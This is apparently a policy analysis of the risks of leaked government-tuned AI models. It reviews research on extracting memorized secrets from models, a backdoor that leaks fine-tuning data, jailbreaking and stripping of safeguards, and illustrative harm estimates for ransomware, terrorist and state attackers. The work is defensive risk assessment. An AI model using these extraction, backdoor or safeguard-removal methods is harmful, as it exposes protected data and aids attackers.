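The plan's best-known risk is a leak inside the government. The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026) describes the worry that a shared model could reveal an operative's name to a department with no right to know it. Fortune (2026) reported in April that startups that adapt AI for agencies have been working on a similar problem.

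Later developments involve using models on classified networks, which does not require training them on secrets. In May the Pentagon approved eight companies' AI for networks that handle secret and more highly classified data, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that by September about 90% of the military's classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies'. Vincent calls the models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned" but does not say what data the tuning used.

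#### The 2025 contracts

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all include an "information sharing" provision, under which the Pentagon and the companies share data with each other. According to Biddle, the companies could receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI.

The provision does not show that anyone trained a model on this material. Engineers can learn what the Pentagon needs from a briefing without training a model on it. A test dataset is more likely to influence training, because a company that knows how its customer will grade the model has a strong incentive to train on similar tasks. The disputed OpenAI document that The Intercept obtained also calls for "refinement" of models on "national security problem sets", but it does not describe the problems or the data.

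#### Defense Llama and other military fine-tunes

Companies have been more open about tuning models on unclassified military material. In November 2024, Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 fine-tuned on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. Scale offered the model only inside controlled government environments, but much of the material it was tuned on is public. Restricted access to a military model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it contains many secrets.

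Smaller firms are tuning open-weight models for surveillance and battlefield command. These models are usually less capable than the best public ones. A person interviewed in Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) argued that a model "85% as capable" is better than GPT-5 if it works where troops can't reach a data center. A model that runs near the front is easier to steal, because an enemy might capture the computer it runs on. Most criminals would gain little from such a model, because public ones are better at nearly everything they want to do.

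FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, who measured how often models refuse soldiers' questions, take a stricter view of the danger. They wrote that good military models "must be protected" with state-of-the-art security even if developers trained them only on unclassified, public data. They also keep their military test questions private for national security reasons.

A thief would benefit from the work of finding thousands of scattered manuals, discarding the outdated ones and turning the rest into training examples. The thief might also learn from the model which documents the military considers important. But a rival state can collect the same manuals and tune its own model on them. FitzGerald and colleagues do not measure how much work a stolen model would save such a state, and the saving is probably modest for one that has studied the U.S. military for decades.

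### How much training text a thief could recover

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, in which a model's weights store a text in some form, from extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the text. A model may have memorized a text that nobody manages to extract.

Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call something extraction, because shorter matches can be coincidences. Cooper disputes another paper's claim that tuned models could reproduce 85% to 90% of a book, because that paper counted matches as short as five words and gave the models detailed summaries of the passages. But many government secrets are much shorter than 37 words. To test whether a model memorized an agent's name, an evaluator has to compare the model with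 one that wasn't trained on the name.

#### The high end

The most striking extraction results come from famous books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without jailbreaking either, but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

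These results show that a large commercial model can store hundreds of pages. They are a poor guide to what would happen with a classified report, because text from a famous novel appears all over the internet and so probably appears many times in training data. Even with the eleven copyrighted books in the study, most experiments recovered 10% or less.

#### Repetition and the training task

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) tested how often a secret has to appear in the tuning data before someone can recover it. The researchers put 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1 to 50 times, into the tuning data for four small models and trained for three passes. The simulated attacker knew the text just before each secret.

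Two of the models revealed at least half of the secrets that appeared 10 times. A third reached that level only at 50 appearances, and the fourth never did. Its developer had originally trained it with differential privacy, a method that adds noise so that no single example has much influence on the weights. When Noor and colleagues used differential privacy for the tuning itself, they recovered no secrets from any of the four models. The loss in ordinary performance varied from model to model.

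*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker link between repetition and recovery in real medical records. The researchers tuned models on German hospital records and tried to recover the names of patients, doctors and other people. In one small model, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they recovered it.

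The training tasks may explain the difference. Noor and colleagues trained their models to write out private details, while the models trained on hospital records had to learn answers that didn't depend on the names. If so, a government model that learns to draft reports full of names is a greater risk than one that learns to sort reports by topic.

Szep and colleagues also showed why a tuned model should be compared with its base model. Given a strong hint, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced 83 correct names before tuning on the records and 48 afterward. The untuned model was presumably guessing common names. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, tuning raised the number of correct names from 25 to 91, but the number of different names stayed at 15. Tuning did not consistently increase recovery in the models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

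Other experiments did find clear increases. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested models that, unlike most chatbots, can fill in missing text in any order. One such model revealed almost nothing before it was tuned on a collection of company emails. After five passes through the emails, 18% to 35% of its answers were correct.

Training for too long also increases memorization. In *TRAP* (2026), very small models trained past their best performance on unseen text ranked the true secret above every decoy 27% of the time, up from 8%. Training on large, varied text collections may have much less effect. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that a score for near-verbatim recall rose only from 0.038 to 0.046 over three stages of training.

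Most of these tuning experiments used models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, far below the trillions that Lambert estimated for leading hosted models. None used classified data. Larger models tend to memorize more, but the hospital study suggests that tuning may not increase memorization in a simple way, so these rates are not direct estimates for a government variant.

#### What access to the weights adds

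A thief with the weights can retrain the model and may recover more of the facts it learned than someone who can only ask it questions. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that further tuning without any of the original private data raised the recovery of facts the model had learned earlier by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, recovery rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had been trained on the facts, while the same procedure produced no gain in a matching model that had not.

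The facts were people's email addresses, which are often based on their names. Recovery was much weaker for facts with no pattern, and after the researchers had trained the model to forget the information. A random password should therefore be harder to recover this way than an address built from someone's name.

A hostile developer could build a model to leak the data that others later train it on. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that a hidden back door in an open-weight model let its creator recover up to 94.9% of the questions someone else later used to tune it. That figure assumes ideal conditions, including that the creator knows how every question begins. An agency therefore has good reason to check where an open-weight model came from before training it on secrets.

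#### From recovery rates to lost secrets

An example with invented numbers shows how these rates combine. Suppose a variant trains on 10,000 sensitive facts. Five hundred appear often enough for a thief to recover half of them, and the other 9,500 appear once, so the thief recovers only 1% of them. The thief gets 250 + 95 = 345 facts in total. If only 30% of the model's answers are correct, the thief also gets 805 false ones.

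A spy agency could check these answers against other intelligence, but a criminal usually could not. The thief also needs to know what to ask. In several of these experiments, the simulated attacker had the words leading up to the secret, which someone who has never seen the classified document would not have.

Anyone who can copy terabytes of weights from a classified network might be able to copy the training documents instead, which are complete and accurate. A leaked model therefore adds the most harm when it was kept somewhere the documents were not, such as a contractor's data center, a less secure network or a computer in the field.

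### Whether skills are as hard to replace as secrets

An attacker can often get a skill without government data, as Z.ai's training of GLM-5.3 on simulated tasks suggests. Government data would be harder to replace if it included records of real operations against well-defended targets. There is no public evidence that any developer has trained a variant on such records, though the records themselves would be unlikely to become public.

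Other skills matter mainly to states. Anthropic says it has improved how Claude Gov handles languages and intelligence documents. Those improvements would help a foreign intelligence service sort stolen American files, but they would do little for a ransomware gang. A model that has learned how the U.S. military selects targets might help an enemy predict an attack or hide from one.

A thief may not need a model's weights to copy its specialized skill. In an experiment described in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers recovered instructions from a tuned model's training data, collected the model's answers to 5,040 of them, and trained another model on the results. The second model gained much of the first one's specialized performance. The researchers chose favorable conditions, including selecting the recovered instructions most similar to the originals,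 so a real thief would probably do worse.

### The stolen NSA tools

The best-known case of unique government material causing widespread harm is a set of hacking tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published on 14 April 2017. Microsoft later said the tools had come from the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a Windows flaw that let an attacker take over other computers on a network without anyone clicking on anything.

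Four weeks later, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and disrupted hospitals across England. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June, the NotPetya attack combined EternalBlue with another of the stolen exploits and a tool for stealing passwords. Both governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya began in Ukraine but crippled companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

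L − B was large because attackers had no comparable tool that worked so reliably. Some of the harm might have happened anyway, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw a month before the leak and skilled attackers could eventually have built their own exploit from the fix. But the leak gave everyone a finished exploit at once. Models can now do some of the work of building an exploit from a fix, so a leaked exploit for a flaw that already has a fix would give attackers a shorter head start.

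Leaked hacking tools such as EternalBlue are a poor comparison for a leaked model. EternalBlue was a working program, so an exact copy worked as well as the original. A model trained on it might reproduce only fragments, and one wrong line can make an exploit useless. The leaked tools also ran on ordinary computers, while a large stolen model may need 100 specialized chips. Nobody has shown that any government variant has been trained on secret hacking tools.

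A leaked model could be worse than EternalBlue in one respect, because a capable model can look for new flaws after defenders fix the old ones, while EternalBlue lost most of its value against organizations that installed Microsoft's fix. But that ability comes mostly from the underlying model rather than from government data or tuning, so the comparison with public and open-weight models should cover it.

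If an agency did train a variant repeatedly on its own unpublished exploits, the 2017 case would be a much better guide to the harm from a leak. The simplest protection is to keep the exploits out of the training data and supply them only when the model needs them. Someone who stole the model would then have to steal the exploits separately.

### How to test what the government data adds

An evaluator with the right clearance could compare the tuned model with its base model, using the same tools and number of attempts for both. The evaluator should remove both models' refusals first, because otherwise a difference in scores might reflect willingness to answer rather than knowledge. FitzGerald and colleagues' scoring already makes this distinction.

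To test for memorized secrets, the evaluator needs facts from the training data and similar facts that the developer left out, as in Noor and colleagues' experiment. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| | Facts in the training data | Similar facts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 12% correct | 5% correct |
| Base model | 4% correct | 4% correct |

The tuned model gains 8 points on the facts it trained on. But it also gains 1 point on facts it never saw, because tuning made it a better guesser. The gain from memorization is therefore:

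(12 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 7 percentage points

For skills, the evaluator should instead compare the tuned model with a base model that is given public military manuals while it runs, since a rival state can do the same. If the base model scores 50% alone and 70% with the manuals, and the tuned model scores 72%, then the tuning adds only 2 points for that rival. The evaluator should also run both models on simulated cyberattacks and count any gain from the tuning in L.

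An evaluator who only asks the models questions would underestimate what a thief could recover from stolen weights. The evaluator should also let a skilled team retrain both models and then measure the difference again, because Li and colleagues found that retraining can bring back facts that had become hard to recover.

The government may soon have some of the necessary tests. ExecutiveGov describes a request for benchmarks that resist gaming and cover unclassified, secret and top secret work. The benchmarks are meant to test whether models are useful for missions, but an agency could also run them on a base model to see what the agency's data contributed.

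Even if an evaluator tries to recover 1,000 randomly chosen secrets from the model and gets none, the same methods could still recover up to about 0.3% of all the secrets it was trained on, at 95% confidence. For a model trained on 100,000 secrets, that would be up to about 300, and a thief with better methods might recover more.

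## A worked estimate for four kinds of attacker

The same leak could be nearly worthless to one attacker and very useful to another, so this estimate starts with the attackers, as the framework of Kapoor and colleagues does, and considers four in turn. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a permissive government model and passes them on. The model is better at hacking than any open-weight model, and it wasn't trained on secret data. The harm figures in this table are invented.

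| Attacker | Best existing tool | What the leaked model adds | Able to run the weights? | How long the advantage lasts | Added harm (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled individual | A small stripped open-weight model or a poorly protected hosted one | Little | No, but might buy access from someone who can | As long as the seller stays in business and ahead of free models | 1 successful attack per 100 buyers |
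| Criminal extortion group | A large stripped open-weight model | More successful break-ins | Yes, but the cost could take most of the profit | 4 months, or less if the model is older | 12.8 successful attacks |
| Terrorist group seeking a biological weapon | A stripped open-weight model and published science | Unknown, possibly nothing | Perhaps, on rented chips | Unknown | 0 to 2,500 expected deaths |
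| Well-funded state service | Its own hackers and AI models | Little for attacks, more for its AI research | Yes | Months for attacks, perhaps longer for research | 0.4 break-ins, plus research gains |

### The criminal group in full

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the best public starting point. It models a ransomware group of about ten people with roughly $1 million. The group breaks into small and medium-sized companies, steals and encrypts their data, and demands payment. The paper estimates that, without useful help from AI, the group makes 200 attempts a year, with a plausible range of 75 to 500, and succeeds in 6.4% of them.

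Both figures are rough. The researchers got the 6.4% by multiplying their estimates for each step, such as a 60% chance of getting in and a 65% chance of spreading to other machines. They estimated 150 attempts a year from the group's working hours, 350 from past attacks, and 400 from the income needed to keep the team motivated, then settled on 200.

Now suppose a group makes 40 attempts a month, near the top of that range. It succeeds 12% of the time with a stripped open-weight model and would succeed 20% of the time with the leaked one. If the advantage lasts four months, the leak adds:

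40 × (0.20 − 0.12) × 4 = 12.8 successful attacks

Murray and colleagues estimate that a successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, counting the 70% of victims who don't pay. The 12.8 extra attacks would therefore cost victims about $10.4 million.

The group would collect only about $2.1 million of that, and might owe a fifth of it to the supplier of its ransomware. Running a model the size of Mythos for four months would cost about $1.2 million at Lambert's rough estimate of $10,000 a day, which is more than the group starts with. After both expenses, its profit would be about $500,000. A smaller or compressed model would be a much better deal.

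#### How much the answer moves

Each row changes one thing in the example and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Successful attacks added |
|---|---|
| None | 12.8 |
| The model is three months old when it leaks, so the window is one month | 3.2 |
| The leak is a login that the owner revokes after two weeks | 1.6 |
| The group makes 200 attempts a year | 5.3 |
| The open-weight model succeeds 16% of the time | 6.4 |
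| The advantage shrinks steadily to zero over the four months | 6.4 |
| The leaked model lets the group make 50 attempts a month | 20.8 |

Only the last row raises the total, because the ten extra attempts a month count at the full 20% success rate.

#### Which inputs have evidence behind them

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 40 a month | Loose anchor: Murray and colleagues' range of 75 to 500 a year |
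| Success with the open-weight model | 12% | Guess, set above their 6.4% without AI |
| Success with the leaked model | 20% | Guess |
| Window for a new model | 4 months | Measured on tests: the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI found |
| Time to revoke a login | 2 weeks | One case: outsiders had access to Mythos Preview for at least 14 days |
| Cost per successful attack | $815,000 | Estimate based partly on surveys of victims |

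The two success rates are the weakest inputs, and the result depends heavily on the difference between them. Tests on simulated networks can't supply them directly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack, as the best public stand-in for the ability to carry out such attacks, but cautions that it does not directly estimate how often criminals succeed. The samples are also small. GPT-5.5 finished the attack in two runs out of ten, which is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

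Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would increase the harm from this kind of ransomware group, then put the same questions to a language model simulating experts. The human estimates were much higher, in some cases more than ten times the model's.

#### Whether multiplying guesses is worthwhile

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubts that anyone learns much by multiplying attackers, attempts, success rates and damage, and would rather ask experts directly about the specific model. The doubt is reasonable because errors in the inputs also multiply. If three inputs are each double their true value, the result is eight times too high.

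Direct answers can be just as far off. Halstead and Righetti used both methods in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) to study worms, malicious programs that spread between computers on their own. When they asked directly about total yearly damage from worms that destroy or lock data, the median estimate was about $15 billion among experts and about $10 billion among forecasters. The historical average is closer to $1 billion, and Halstead and Righetti found the direct answers implausible.

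The multiplication is most useful for showing what to find out next. In the example, it shows that revoking a stolen login after two weeks prevents seven eighths of the added attacks, which an expert's single overall figure would not show.

### The unskilled individual

AI probably helps novices hack, but a leak would change little for them. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, novices who completed a hacking challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up prompts. A permissive model would spare novices these refusals, but so would an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, running on their own computer.

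An individual can't afford to run the leaked weights and would have to buy access from someone who can. Suppose 100 people buy access for a month, each attempts one attack, and the model raises their success rate from 2% to 3%. The leak then adds one successful attack, probably a small one.

Amateurs far outnumber organized gangs, but they don't need a leaked model to write a convincing phishing email, because models anyone can already download are good enough. Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime, compared with a world without AI. About 73% of that came from phishing, email fraud and simple malware, the usual crimes of less skilled attackers. Anterola and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative and the large share for simple crimes as a modeling choice. Even if the $68 billion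 figure is right, it is a poor guide to the harm a leak would add, because it includes harm that people can already do with downloadable models.

Worms are a possible exception. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers, according to Halstead and Righetti. Better security has since made this much harder, and the main obstacle is now writing an exploit that can spread without anyone clicking on anything.

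Halstead and Righetti asked experts and forecasters to imagine a freely available model that let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write such exploits. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 at 41%, about 3.5 times the chance without further AI progress. The median forecaster said 15%, a threefold increase. The survey had about 20 respondents and took place before Mythos Preview came out.

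Some respondents thought less skilled attackers were more likely to cause enormous damage by accident. So if a leaked model can write these exploits and open-weight models can't, one careless person could do more harm than the ransomware group. The leak adds little to this danger if open-weight models can write them too.

### The terrorist group

For a biological attack, even a very small probability can outweigh everything else in the estimate. An attack succeeds only if every step works. Anterola and colleagues point out that AI helps mostly with information, while other steps require hands-on skill and face physical obstacles. Even a lot of help with planning may therefore leave the chance of success very low.

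That is less reassuring when success could kill a million people. Suppose the leaked model raises a group's chance of planning an attack correctly from 50% to 75%, and its chance of completing all the other steps is 0.1%. The overall chance rises from 0.05% to 0.075%. If analysts expect 0.1 serious attempts during the window (a one in ten chance of a single attempt), the leak adds:

0.1 × (0.00075 − 0.0005) × 1,000,000 = 25 expected deaths

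The chance of a successful biological attack in this example is below 1 in 10,000, so almost certainly nobody would die. But if an analyst valued each life at $10 million, the 25 expected deaths would count as $250 million, about 24 times the damage from the ransomware group. I include this conversion only to illustrate how easily the biological case can dominate a combined total.

The estimate of 25 deaths is very uncertain. If an open-weight model gives the same planning help, the leak adds no deaths. It adds 2,500 deaths if the leaked model raises the planning step to 100%, the other steps have a 1% chance, and analysts expect 0.5 attempts. Public evidence doesn't rule out either case. The trial with 153 novices, for example, was too small to exclude a doubling of success at laboratory tasks, and it didn't test trained biologists.

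A range of 0 to 2,500 therefore reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. Anterola and colleagues gave no number for biology because they judged the evidence too thin. That is defensible for setting a legal threshold, but an agency guarding a model has to choose a level of protection, and with a wide range it can at least see that the worst plausible case is severe.

It is also unclear whether a terrorist group would use the leaked weights. It would probably have to rent chips to run them, which would leave a payment trail it would want to avoid. The group would be safer running an open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards, on its own computers, though that model would be less capable. Nobody has measured how far open-weight models lag in laboratory help, so it is unknown how long the leaked model would stay ahead.

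### The state service

A well-funded intelligence service has little need for a model that refuses less. It can pay people to find jailbreaks or strip the safeguards from a large open-weight model for a few thousand dollars. It also has expert hackers, who may already know of unpublished flaws. Respondents in Halstead and Righetti's survey likewise expected safeguards to hinder mainly less skilled attackers.

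If an espionage group carries out five operations a month and the leaked model raises its success rate from 48% to 50%, the model adds 0.4 break-ins on average over four months. Even that small increase might matter a great deal if the target is a weapons program, so the number of successful break-ins is a poor measure of the harm from espionage.

In Murray and colleagues' espionage scenario, expected harm even fell when a top state service used the AI of late 2025, because the simulated experts thought the tools would get in the way. The researchers suspect that part of the drop came from how the simulated experts handled uncertainty, and models have improved a lot since then, so this result deserves little weight.

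The service would probably gain more from the model itself. With the weights, the service's engineers could study the model's design, train it further, and use its answers to train their own models without account limits or bans. Fewer refusals would make some of this more convenient, but a stolen copy of the public version would offer most of the same benefits.

The government variant matters more if the agency or its contractor guards its copy less carefully than the developer guards the original, because that copy is then easier for the state to steal.

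The formula misses most of these research gains, which could be expressed as months of development saved. If the state's own models are seven months behind the frontier and studying the stolen one cuts that to five, its hackers would have better models for every operation until the gain wore off. No public study measures how much a stolen model would speed up a rival's research, so any figure is a guess and should appear on a separate line with a range.

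### Common mistakes

The ransomware example shows how much some of these mistakes can matter.

1. Comparing the leak with a public model that refuses. The sign is a baseline success rate close to the rate without AI. Using 6.4% instead of 12% in the example gives 21.8 added attacks instead of 12.8.

2. Counting refusals instead of successes. A report with this problem gives the share of requests each model answers but never says whether the answers worked. By that measure, the most heavily stripped version of EdgeRunner's military model would look good, although it had lost about a third of its score on military tasks.

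3. Averaging away the hardest tasks. Look for a single overall score with no breakdown by difficulty. Kimi K3's overall score on building exploits in the tests by UK AISI and CAISI, for example, gives no hint that it never achieved full code execution, which is all that matters to an attacker who needs full control of a target.

4. Treating the lag as fixed. The giveaway is a lag with no date and no kind of task attached. For a model that leaks at three months old, the longest cyber lag that AISI found in 2025 (ten months) gives 22.4 added attacks, and the shortest it found in July 2026 (four months) gives 3.2.

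5. Ignoring lost monitoring. An estimate with this problem assumes the same number of attempts with and without the leak, even when the attacker's alternative is a hosted model. Suppose the group's best tool is a jailbroken hosted model that also succeeds 12% of the time, and account bans cut its attempts from 40 to 30 a month. The leak then adds 17.6 attacks, because it also frees the group from the bans.

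6. Relying on an interested party's test. The warning sign is that every important number comes from a company that sells or competes with one of the models, or from an agency that wants to keep using it. The bias can go either way. A developer of hosted models may want open-weight models to look dangerous, but exaggerating their abilities would also make a leak of its own model look less harmful.

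### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who has to judge whether a permissive model is safe to supply should ask the developer or agency for these measurements:

- Success rates on complete attacks for the government variant with its remaining refusals removed, the public version with the best known jailbreak, and the strongest open-weight model after skilled people have stripped it and trained it for the task. The testers should use the same tools and computing budget for each, and report the hardest tasks separately. Anterola and colleagues note that a tenfold increase in the budget improved results on simulated attacks by up to 59%.
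- The number of runs behind each rate. Detecting a difference between 12% and 20% with 80% reliability takes about 330 runs per model. At the $85 that AISI estimated for a full run with either Opus model, that comes to about $28,000 per model, which a developer or a defense ministry can easily afford.
- The age of the model in use, and how often the customer installs a newer one.
- The hardware needed to run the weights, including the smallest compressed version that keeps the abilities an attacker wants.
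- How well the access controls work. This includes how often people with false identities get approved, how much simulated misuse the monitoring misses, how often accounts fall into the wrong hands, and how quickly someone revokes a stolen login.
- A list of everyone who holds a copy of the weights, including contractors, with the results of any attempts by hired testers to steal them.
- What government data the developer trained the model on, and what a skilled team could recover from the weights.
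- For biology, results from trained people as well as novices, with a stripped open-weight model as the comparison and a range for the answer.

Anterola and colleagues roughly estimate that keeping the added harm from a restricted release of a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require limiting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. They offer this figure as a target for auditors and don't claim that any existing program meets it.

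An agency may refuse to publish some of these figures because they would help a thief. It could still show them to a reviewer with a security clearance, who could publish a range for the added harm. The easiest figures to collect are the model's age, which the agency should already have on record, and the time it takes to revoke a login, which it can measure with a drill.
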